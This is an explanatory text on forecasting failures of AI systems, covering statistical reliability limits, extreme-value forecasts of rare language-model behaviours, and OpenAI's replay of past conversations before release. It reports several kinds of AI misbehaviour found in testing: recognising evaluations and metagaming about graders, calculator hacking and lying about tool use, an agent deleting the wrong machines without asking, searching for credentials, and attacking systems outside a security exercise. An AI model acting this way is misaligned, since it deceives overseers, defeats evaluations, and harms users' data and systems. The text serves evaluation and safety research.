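Engineers repair a program after each failure, and they can use the trend in its failures to predict how reliable the next version will be. Butler and Finelli examined this method, called reliability growth modelling, with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of repair, and the logarithms of these probabilities lay roughly on a straight line. If the line continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs. But each fault is rarer than the one before, so at ten inputs per second the testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd.

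Butler and Finelli made an exception for systems that rarely receive an input and that testers can run much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, reaching the ten-billion-hour target would take about 16 months. They added that somebody has to decide whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. A shop can quickly check refunds against a database, but medical advice takes longer to check.

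Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a Bayesian argument, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. If the observer has no opinion beforehand and watches a program run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and an observer who wants even odds on a billion hours must already have watched for a billion. An observer who was confident from the start can claim more, but only because of that confidence. In one of their examples, a 1,000-hour test supports a median time to failure of a million hours only if the observer more or less believed that figure before the test.

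Littlewood and Strigini considered what could justify such a belief. One candidate is the track record of the development method. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable program ten times out of ten, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance of it doing so again at 11 in 12, and a 1-in-12 chance of falling short is far too high for an aircraft. Another is having separate teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of their outputs. In experiments this helped much less than one would hope, because inputs that are difficult for one team tend to be difficult for the others too. Combining all the evidence gives more confidence than any single piece does, but not nearly enough to make up the missing orders of magnitude.

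Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that the limit on what engineers can show depends on the system and the evidence available. They denied that their earlier paper had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, though readers often took it that way. They noted that cheap computers now make it possible to simulate very long tests. The doubts then shift to the test equipment and to the *oracle*, which decides whether an output was right. People who test language models have the same difficulty when they use another model as the judge. If the judge misses half of the failures, a bound of 3/*n* becomes 6/*n*.

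In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, written at a British defence laboratory, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing most strongly for validating systems at its strictest level, but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

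### Elicitation probabilities

All of these calculations treat each test as a pass or a fail and count every pass the same. With a language model, a tester can often learn more from a pass if she can read the model's probabilities. In the original kettle example, the model assigned a probability of 0.001 to the wrong amount, "180". A tester who receives the correct refund amount records a pass, but the probabilities also show her how close the query came to failing. Another query might pass with a one-in-a-trillion probability of failure.

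In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), mostly researchers at the AI company Anthropic, built a forecasting method on this difference. They define a query's *elicitation probability* as the probability that running the query again will produce an output with a certain behaviour. If the behaviour is producing a particular sentence, a tester can calculate this probability in a single pass by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each token in the sentence. If many different outputs would count, she has to run the query many times and measure the fraction that show the behaviour, which takes much more computation.

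Most of the risk in a deployment often comes from the few queries most likely to elicit a failure. An evaluation typically has hundreds or thousands of queries, whereas people send deployed models billions a day, and those billions will include queries more likely to elicit a failure than any in the evaluation. So the developer needs to know how the highest probability of failure on any single query grows with the number of queries.

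Suppose that in an evaluation the top query in 100 has an elicitation probability *p* of 0.0001, and the top query in 1,000 has 0.001. One could guess that *p* will keep growing tenfold whenever the number of queries does, but it would then reach 1 at a million queries and 10 at ten million, which is impossible for a probability. Jones and colleagues work with −log *p* instead. In base 10, this is 4 for the top query in 100 and 3 for the top query in 1,000, so it has shrunk by a quarter. If it shrinks by another quarter with every tenfold increase, *p* keeps growing but never reaches 1:

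| Queries | −log₁₀ *p* of the top query | *p* | Score, −ln(−ln *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.0001 | −2.22 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.001 | −1.93 |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.006 | −1.64 |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 0.02 | −1.36 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 0.05 | −1.07 |

The last column shows why Jones and colleagues take a second logarithm. It turns each reduction by a quarter into the same addition of about 0.29, so the scores lie on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. One can then extend the line from 1,000 queries to 100,000.

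Real scores need not behave so well. The argument that they should comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Averages of large samples tend towards the bell curve, and in a similar way maxima of large samples tend, under fairly general conditions, towards one of three distributions. One of these is the Gumbel distribution. If it is the right one for the scores, then among the highest scores the logarithm of the fraction of queries above a given score is approximately a linear function of that score:

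log(1/*n*) = *a* × score(*n*) + *b*

Here score(*n*) is the score that one query in *n* exceeds, and *a* and *b* are constants estimated from the evaluation. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel partly by analogy with training language models, where the error falls in a regular way as developers use more computing power. Searching through more queries for the worst one is, like training, a sort of optimisation. They offer the analogy as an intuition, so the case for the straight line depends mainly on how well it predicts.

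They estimate *a* and *b* by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation. With 1,000 queries, these ten run from about the top 1% to the top 0.1%, and the other 990 play no part in the fit. From the line they forecast three kinds of risk:

- *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the *n* queries. In the invented example, it is 0.02 for 100,000 queries.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above some threshold. One reads the line in the other direction to find it. In the example, only about one query in 100 billion would produce the behaviour more than half the time.
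- *Aggregate risk* is the probability that at least one output shows the behaviour when each query runs once, or 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

These three measures can give very different impressions of the same system. If the line in the example also held for the less dangerous queries, 100,000 queries would have roughly an even chance of producing the behaviour at least once, although the worst of them has only a 2% chance, because many small risks add up. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, too, the aggregate risk could be high even though no single query was likely to produce the behaviour. A developer who fears one catastrophic output will therefore look at the aggregate risk, while one who fears that a reliable trick will spread among users has more reason to look at the other two measures.

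### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments were about dangerous information on ten chemical and nine biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers discarded any that already contained the key word of the answer. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model of each. They divided the queries into small evaluation sets, mostly of 100 to 1,000, and separate "deployment" sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They then used a small set to forecast how bad the worst query in each large set would be, and compared the forecast with the actual result.

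The comparison method, called *log-normal*, fits a bell curve to all the scores in the evaluation, so it depends on ordinary queries as much as extreme ones. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast by Jones and colleagues | Line through the top ten | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information: worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
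| Dangerous information: behaviour frequency | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Dangerous information: aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: worst system prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The line did better in every row. It underestimated the worst-query risk for dangerous information in 34% of cases, against 72% for the log-normal method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give the developer false confidence. Larger evaluations improved the line's forecasts considerably but hardly helped the log-normal method, and they made its forecasts of behaviour frequency worse.

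The absolute accuracy of the forecasts is less clear. The worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the 28% of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. In most of these misses, the forecast and the true probability were probably both tiny, because forecasts differed from the true probability by less than 0.02 on average. Unless people are going to make a trillion attempts, a developer might not mind whether the worst query succeeds once in a billion attempts or once in a trillion.

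These experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, but a model could give the same information in other words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which they sampled at least 100 outputs for each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained the key word. The forecasts' average error for the worst query was only 0.17, or a factor of about 1.5. A developer who assumed that the worst query in deployment would be no worse than the worst in the evaluation would have had an error of 0.47. Most usefully, the forecasts gave warning in 75% of the cases in which no evaluation query worked more than half the time but some deployment query did. A warning system also needs few false alarms, which that percentage doesn't measure.

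The last two rows of the table come from an experiment without attackers. Claude wrote about 100,000 *system prompts* for assistants in fields like sales, medicine and education. A system prompt is the standing instructions that an operator, such as the shop, gives to a model. With each prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions that offered a chance to gain power, avoid being shut down, or copy itself or important information elsewhere. The researchers wanted to know whether some operator's harmless instructions would lead the model to choose the bad answer, when none in the evaluation had. On individual questions, the average error for the worst system prompt was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the log-normal method. When the researchers averaged over groups of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. They caution that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions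 may not match what it does in an open-ended task.

### What the forecasts assume

Jones and colleagues assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution and differ only in number. This assumption will often be wrong, because attackers change their queries when the old ones fail and ordinary users find new uses for a model. The researchers suggest building evaluations from past usage or from a small trial release. Developers have since tried replaying past traffic as a separate forecasting method.

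The forecasts also have to extend much further than anyone has tested. In the experiments, the deployment was at most a thousand times larger than the evaluation, because the researchers had to know the right answer to grade the forecast. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues think the line would extend that far, since the extra distance is short on a logarithmic scale. Butler and Finelli would probably have been more doubtful, having seen the problems with extending a line through six points over twelve orders of magnitude. The paper's own results show some sign of drift. When the researchers used the forecasts to decide which of two models should write attack queries, the forecasts tended to be too high, and more so the further ahead they reached. These errors were on the cautious side, but there is no guarantee that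 errors in other forecasts would be too.

The forecast relies on only ten points, and luck in the evaluation can shift them. Suppose, in the invented example, that the top query in 1,000 had come out at 0.0005 instead of 0.001, with the top query in 100 unchanged. The forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 0.02 to about 0.006. At 0.002, it would rise to about 0.06. Halving or doubling one measurement moves the forecast across a tenfold range, though a fit to ten points is steadier than this two-point example. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to make, so a developer currently gets a single number with no indication of how reliable it is.

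A developer could also search for the worst query by optimising a prompt until the model misbehaves. Jones and colleagues note that such a search may find a query so contrived that nobody would ever send it, or miss a common one. Their own method samples from realistic queries, but it needs a precise description of the behaviour to calculate its probability, so it can forecast the rate only of failures that somebody has already thought of. The engineer could use it for wrong amounts, but she couldn't use it to predict that a chatbot will start promising customers free delivery unless she had thought to look for that too.

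She could keep using the method after launch. If the model's supplier lets her see token probabilities, she can record the probability of a wrong amount for every real refund and track the highest value so far. Jones and colleagues suggest this monitoring because real queries gradually replace the evaluation set, which leaves less room for mismatch, and because each day's traffic can be used to check whether the line still fits. At 5,000 requests a day, she would have 100,000 real queries in 20 days and could compare the highest probability among them with the forecast.

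## Predicting misbehaviour by replaying past conversations

Jones and colleagues' forecasts need a set of queries that resembles real use. A company that already runs a chatbot can test its next model on the many real queries it has on file. If the shop wanted to replace the model behind its chatbot, the engineer could take last month's conversations, cut each one off just after a customer's message, and have the new model write the next reply. The engineer could then count the wrong refunds in these replies without any customer seeing them.

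In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this idea, which they call *deployment simulation*, at OpenAI on GPT-5 series models. They count failures in a large sample of ordinary use and expect about the same rate after release, without extrapolating from extreme cases.

### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

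1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to and including that message.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions that a grader model will use to recognise each kind, and count. The rate in the replayed conversations is the forecast.
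5. After release, they apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare.

In the last step, they check whether the list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the predicted rates were. The third step gives the method an advantage over Jones and colleagues' forecasts, which cover only behaviours somebody has already thought of.

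Each replay stops after a single reply, because a customer who got a different answer would have written a different next message, and the rest of the old conversation would no longer fit. One could simulate the customer too, but in preliminary experiments Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

Most safety tests are designed to provoke failures. OpenAI's *Challenging Prompts*, for example, are real messages that made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI reports the results in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. These results help show how a model handles difficult cases, but a 10% failure rate on such prompts is not an estimate of how often ordinary users will see a failure.

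### Models that recognise a test

Real conversations also help address the problem of *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it, or its reasoning on that basis. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, it will look safer before release than it is afterwards.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can tell evaluations from ordinary use. Williams and colleagues used the same kind of test. They showed complete transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it whether each came from ordinary use or from an evaluation. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from every group of traditional tests as evaluations, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The figure for replayed conversations was 5.1%, according to OpenAI's announcement of the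 method, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The traditional tests ranged from a mathematics competition to private coding tasks, and the model seemed to recognise them by their format, such as a request for a file called "solution.py". Some of the false alarms were conversations in which users really were testing the model informally.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about whether it is in one unless asked. Williams and colleagues therefore also had a monitor read GPT-5.2's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers. In alignment tests, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was in an evaluation in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. More general reasoning about graders and oversight, which the researchers call metagaming, appeared in 62% to 76% of the alignment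 samples and 0.12% of real conversations. On all three measures, the rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations.

This was a fairly easy case, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. In an actual forecast, the new model continues an older model's conversations and might detect that the earlier replies are not its own.

Outside testers have found the same problem in newer models. Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra for strategic deception and sabotage before its release in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible evaluation in 41.1% of Apollo's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence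 for or against Astra's alignment. The publication Transformer pointed out that Astra puts less of its reasoning into words than its predecessors, so the true rate of evaluation awareness may be higher. The blogger thezvi reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that a later OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

### The forecast for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, tracking 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing the result of a tool call. The researchers forecast the rates for GPT-5.4 and worked out in retrospect what the method would have predicted for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

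The researchers registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The new forecasts were therefore blind to the outcomes but not produced entirely before deployment. OpenAI's announcement calls them pre-registered and does not mention the update.

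Replay was good at predicting the direction of large changes. When a real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, replay got the direction right in 84% of cases. On the nine categories that the Challenging Prompts also cover, it was right in 12 of 13 such cases, and the Challenging Prompts were right in seven. Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where none of the models had failed on any prompt, so the prompts predicted no change. For smaller changes, replay was right in eight of 14 cases and the Challenging Prompts in nine, both little better than chance.

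The predicted rates were also fairly close to the real ones. Across the three models, the median error was a factor of 1.5, and the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But repeating the old rates would probably have given a high correlation too, because some categories are a hundred times more common than others whichever model people use.

The first of the study's three registered hypotheses was that replay would beat exactly this guess, that every rate would stay where it had been under GPT-5.2. The data did not support it. The researchers scored each forecast by how surprising it made the real outcome. For a forecast rate *p* and *K* failures in *N* replies, the score is

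−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

and lower is better. Replay had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories but a slightly worse average (*p*-value 0.66). These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
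| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, replay correctly predicted that a common form of deception would triple. But its poor forecast for fabricated facts almost exactly cancelled out this success. Calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining gap between replay and the guess, though replay would have done slightly worse than the guess even without it.

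The guess is hard to beat when rates change little. Replay had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Williams and colleagues reasonably care more about the large changes, but a developer cannot know beforehand which categories will have them, so she cannot rely on replay only for those.

The second hypothesis was that replay would predict better than rates estimated from the Challenging Prompts. It did so in six of nine categories, with a *p*-value of 0.047. The researchers do not treat this result as confirmatory, because they found a mistake in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes, and correcting it improved those estimates. The original forecasts, made before the release, did not significantly support either hypothesis.

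The third hypothesis was that any new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in fewer than about three in 100,000 replies. An audit of real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kinds. The researchers assumed that the audit would catch anything that appeared at least ten times among the roughly 700,000 conversations. A behaviour at the hypothesis's threshold rate would appear 20 times on average, and very rarely fewer than ten times. The assumption about the audit is the weak point, because the evidence for it comes from a single behaviour.

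### Calculator hacking

That behaviour was *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. It is a form of reward hacking that appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers know of no other significant new misalignment in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. They later found it by auditing a simulated release of GPT-5.1. The same audit, run before the real release, would have alerted them to a new kind of failure. However, the behaviour was relatively common, so this result is weak evidence that the audit would catch a rarer one.

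The forecast for GPT-5.4 was much less accurate. It was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. A developer relying on the forecast would have believed that the problem had almost disappeared in the new model, when it had become three times as common.

An error like this may arise because people asked GPT-5.4 different things from what they had asked GPT-5.2, or because the test environment differed from the real product. To separate the two causes, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. These contain the messages users actually sent it, so apart from chance, any gap between the replayed rate and the real rate comes from the environment. The effect of changed traffic is found by comparing the rate in these replays with the rate when GPT-5.4 replays GPT-5.2's conversations. The two factors multiply to give the total error,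 and sometimes they partly cancel.

With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The total error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was generating the replies with different software from the real product's. They have since corrected this. The diagnosis is encouraging because a company can fix its test software more easily than it can predict what people will ask. But Williams and colleagues found the problem using real conversations with GPT-5.4, and a developer does not have such conversations before release.

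Traffic also changes while a model is in use. In the typical category, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. OpenAI was also adjusting its system prompts during that time, so the users may not be the only cause. The researchers sampled from a long period and now think the most recent conversations might have been a better choice.

### Replaying work that uses tools

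Replay is harder when a model acts as well as talks. If the shop's new model asks for an order record during a replay, it must receive a plausible answer, and if it issues a refund, no money should leave the account. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a simulation for customer-service agents at the digital bank Nubank in which tools return invented replies in the correct format. The simulation caught failed tool calls before they affected customers, but integration took most of the engineering effort, and the formats and simulated customers needed constant upkeep. The paper presents the simulation as useful for development decisions, though not as a perfect reproduction of real use.

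A coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each may depend on files that have since changed. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator could consult the original run, a copy of the code from the time, a database of earlier tool replies, and network services that it could read but not alter.

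A judge model then saw the real and the simulated continuation of each task and had to pick the real one. Without these aids, the judge picked the simulated one in 11.6% of pairs. With all of them, it did so in 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. The researchers had tuned the simulator against this judge, though they had also strengthened the judge. In OpenAI's later simulations of newer models, the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, and it picked the simulated continuation in 42% to 43% of pairs.

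### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI had already estimated rates of disallowed content on ordinary traffic in its system cards for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. In the card for GPT-5.6 Sol, the first major release after the study, OpenAI forecast that the model would conceal uncertainty about 10% less often than GPT-5.5 and misrepresent completed work about 30% less often. It compared simulations of the two models, so any distortion that affected both equally would cancel out. The statistical test was lenient enough that chance alone could make up to one in ten unchanged categories look changed. Calculator hacking did not appear in the simulation, but this offers limited reassurance because the earlier simulation had predicted almost none for GPT-5.4.

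The card for GPT-5.6 Sol was also an opportunity to check the forecasts for GPT-5.5. OpenAI wrote that it had changed the simulation too much since then to do this fairly, and that it would prioritise such checks in future cards. It did replay GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations and found a median error of 1.5. This tests the environment, but not whether the earlier forecasts came true.

The forecasts for coding agents inside OpenAI did better. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take "severity 3" actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI defines these as misaligned actions that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to. When it monitored its employees' real use, it saw increases "of similar magnitude". In one case, a user had authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines. The agent could not find them, so it chose three others without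 asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. It later admitted that the user might have lost unsaved work. OpenAI could expect a certain number of such actions, even though this user did not expect anything like it. The comparison between the simulation and real use is rough, because some of the replayed tasks came from employees already using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

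OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs at severity 3 or above, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference too large to explain by chance. However, Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials. The card's alignment section does not report how accurate the ChatGPT forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol were.

Signs of evaluation awareness also appeared in these replays, in Astra's reasoning on 9.6% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol's on 2.8%, compared with 0.76% for the original runs, which came from several models. OpenAI gave several reasons for trusting the comparison anyway. When it excluded every task in which either model had voiced a suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. Metagaming was about equally common in simulated and real use, and the judge often mistook simulated runs for real ones. But the judge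 was GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra may have been better at telling the two apart. Excluding tasks with voiced suspicions also leaves in any where a model was suspicious without saying so.

### What old conversations leave out

The kettle refund could not have appeared in OpenAI's ChatGPT forecasts. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to train on their data. They left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and everything that came through the interface that other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models, such as a shop's chatbot. To predict such a refund, a shop would have to replay its own conversations, with its own instructions and refund tool.

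OpenAI also grades itself, since it chooses the categories and its own models write the replies, judge them and simulate the tools. Because it uses the same grader before and after release, a forecast can match the later measurement perfectly even if both are wrong. For example, a grader that misses half of all fabricated facts will miss about half in both the replays and real use. Several categories also depend on the chain of thought. The grader counts a fabricated fact only when the model's reasoning shows that it was knowingly made up, so a model that wrote down less of its reasoning would appear more honest.

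Outsiders can do some of this work with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, which users shared in return for free access. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three models. Predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations, and the replays correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons. Outsiders usually cannot read a model's full reasoning, and without it the average error for the misalignment categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance. Both the tested models and the model in the WildChat conversations were OpenAI's, so WildChat may work less well for other companies' models. No one has shown that such a substitute works for agents.

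The method will probably miss very rare failures, such as one that happens once in ten million conversations when only a million are replayed. OpenAI puts the practical limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the bias afterwards, and they cite Jones and colleagues' forecasts among the work to build on. Sampling this way would not help predict failures caused by something that no past conversation contains.

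In September 2026 OpenAI launched *dots*, agents based on Astra that work for long periods and follow up by email and text message. OpenAI tested them on chains of tasks in which the limits on their actions often changed. The share of runs with a moderate overstep rose from 8.6% to 19.7% when the number of tasks between the first and the last increased from five to ten. None of the oversteps was severe. A method that replays one turn at a time could easily miss this build-up.

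The choice of situations can matter even more. In the replayed coding tasks, the monitor flagged 0.063% of Astra's runs at severity 3 or above. The UK's AI Security Institute gave the same model very difficult simulated security exercises in which someone seemed to have left the internet connection on by accident. Astra carried out attacks outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in two of 500 when they ruled out its use more explicitly. The attacks included offering malicious code to an open-source project. Everything took place in a simulation, and Astra often considered that possibility, so the institute does not yet know how far the result applies to real systems. OpenAI could not have found the 12% rate by replaying its employees' coding tasks, because presumably very few of them had asked an agent to do anything like these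 exercises.

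## Why systems behave in use in ways that testing did not show

The simplest reason a system behaves unexpectedly after release is that testing left out situations that occur in use, as in OpenAI's replays. But tests with realistic inputs can also mislead. Two models with the same score may behave differently in use, a model may fail at an easier task than one it has just completed, and training for one purpose may change behaviour elsewhere. Models may also recognise that they are being tested, and components that work separately may fail together. Some of these causes hide only how often a known failure will happen, while others hide that the failure is possible at all.

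### Inputs that the test did not contain

A test score is an average over the inputs in the test, so the failure rate in use can differ if the mix of inputs does. This is why the shop's failure rate goes up before Christmas. Suppose one refund request in ten normally concerns an order with several items, and the chatbot gets 1% of those wrong and all the others right, for the usual failure rate of one in a thousand. If the share of such orders rises to three in ten in December, the rate rises to three in a thousand, or 15 wrong refunds a day. Researchers call a difference between the tested inputs and those in use *distribution shift*.

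The engineer could have predicted this increase from the two separate rates and a guess about Christmas shopping. But she has no rate to work with when customers start sending something the test left out. Image classifiers show how far accuracy can drop in such cases. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network for recognising objects in photographs. The copies were right 75.9% of the time on the usual test images from ImageNet, but only 25.9% of the time on ObjectNet, which shows objects in more varied settings and positions that people do not find difficult. The comparison is rough because ObjectNet covers only 113 of ImageNet's categories.

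Sometimes a model learns a clue that works only in the data used to train and test it. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The marks were informative in the training images and would have been just as informative in test images from the same source. But a clinic would use the classifier to help doctors judge whether a lesion was cancerous, before they had drawn any marks.

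These results are old, and by 2020 a larger network, BiT, already scored 52.0% on ObjectNet. The OpenAI replays give a more recent figure for a chatbot. Changed traffic alone would have made the forecasts for GPT-5.4 wrong by a factor of about 2.5 at most. But that traffic changed only as much as it ordinarily does between releases, and a company that moves a model into a new line of work should expect a larger change. In both the shop and ChatGPT, the shift hid how often failures that were already listed would occur. New inputs can also cause a new kind of failure, which reweighting old results would not reveal.

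### Models that pass the same test and then differ

D'Amour and colleagues were mainly interested in how their 50 copies differed. They had trained all of them on the same images in the same way, changing only the random seed, a number from which the software derives its random choices.

The equation *x* + *y* = 10 has many solutions, so checking that two numbers add up to ten doesn't identify which solution they are. Training a network is similar. Training is *underspecified* if it could produce many different networks that do about equally well on the test. It produces one of them more or less arbitrarily, and the developer learns only that this network passed.

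| Test images | Average accuracy of the 50 copies | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Contrast altered | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Brightness altered | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The standard deviation of the scores, roughly how far a typical copy was from the average, was about 24 times as large on pixelated images as on the standard test. If the scores followed a bell curve, the best and worst copies would have been about 11 points apart. A developer could not have picked the better copies by their scores on the standard test, because those scores had no clear correlation with performance on the altered images.

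The table also shows that pixelation lowered every copy's score by about 56 points, give or take a few depending on the random seed. Distribution shift therefore caused most of the drop, and underspecification caused the differences between copies.

A difference of a few points may still matter in medicine. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random starting values at the last stage of training. They then tested the copies on photographs from a type of camera not in the training data. The copies differed more on the new camera than on the standard test, and chance is an unlikely explanation (*p* = 0.007), although there were only 287 photographs. Two copies had confidence scores that were about equally reliable on each of the four familiar cameras but noticeably different in reliability on the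 new one.

The standard test did not show how much trouble this particular copy of the model would have with a new camera, although some trouble was foreseeable. Similarly, when a developer retrains a model and gets the same score as before, other aspects of its behavior may have changed. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing directly for each property that the application needs, but this reveals a problem with new cameras only if someone thinks to test them.

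### Abilities that appear unevenly

Developers can predict a new language model's *loss* very well. The loss measures how little probability the model gives to the token that comes next, averaged over a large variety of text. As developers use more data and computing power, the loss falls along a regular curve, known as a scaling law. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) contrasted this regularity with how unpredictable the model's specific capabilities, inputs and outputs are. Because the loss is an average over so much text, it can fall smoothly while a particular skill stays flat for a long time and then improves.

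*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some tasks, models did no better than chance up to a certain size and much better beyond it, so nobody could have predicted the improvement by extrapolating from the smaller models. New abilities also make new failures possible. For example, once a model can write working database commands, it could delete a database with one.

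Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness might come from the way researchers keep score. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument: all-or-nothing measures such as exact match show sharp jumps where the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and only a perfect answer counts. The chance of a perfect answer is then *p*^10:

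| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 34.9% |

At 0.98, the chance of a perfect answer is 82%. The first column rises in equal steps, but a researcher who tested only a few sizes of model and looked only at the second column would report that the ability appeared suddenly. If this were the whole explanation, developers could forecast the jump by measuring token probabilities in small models. The forecasts from elicitation probabilities similarly use information that a pass-or-fail test discards.

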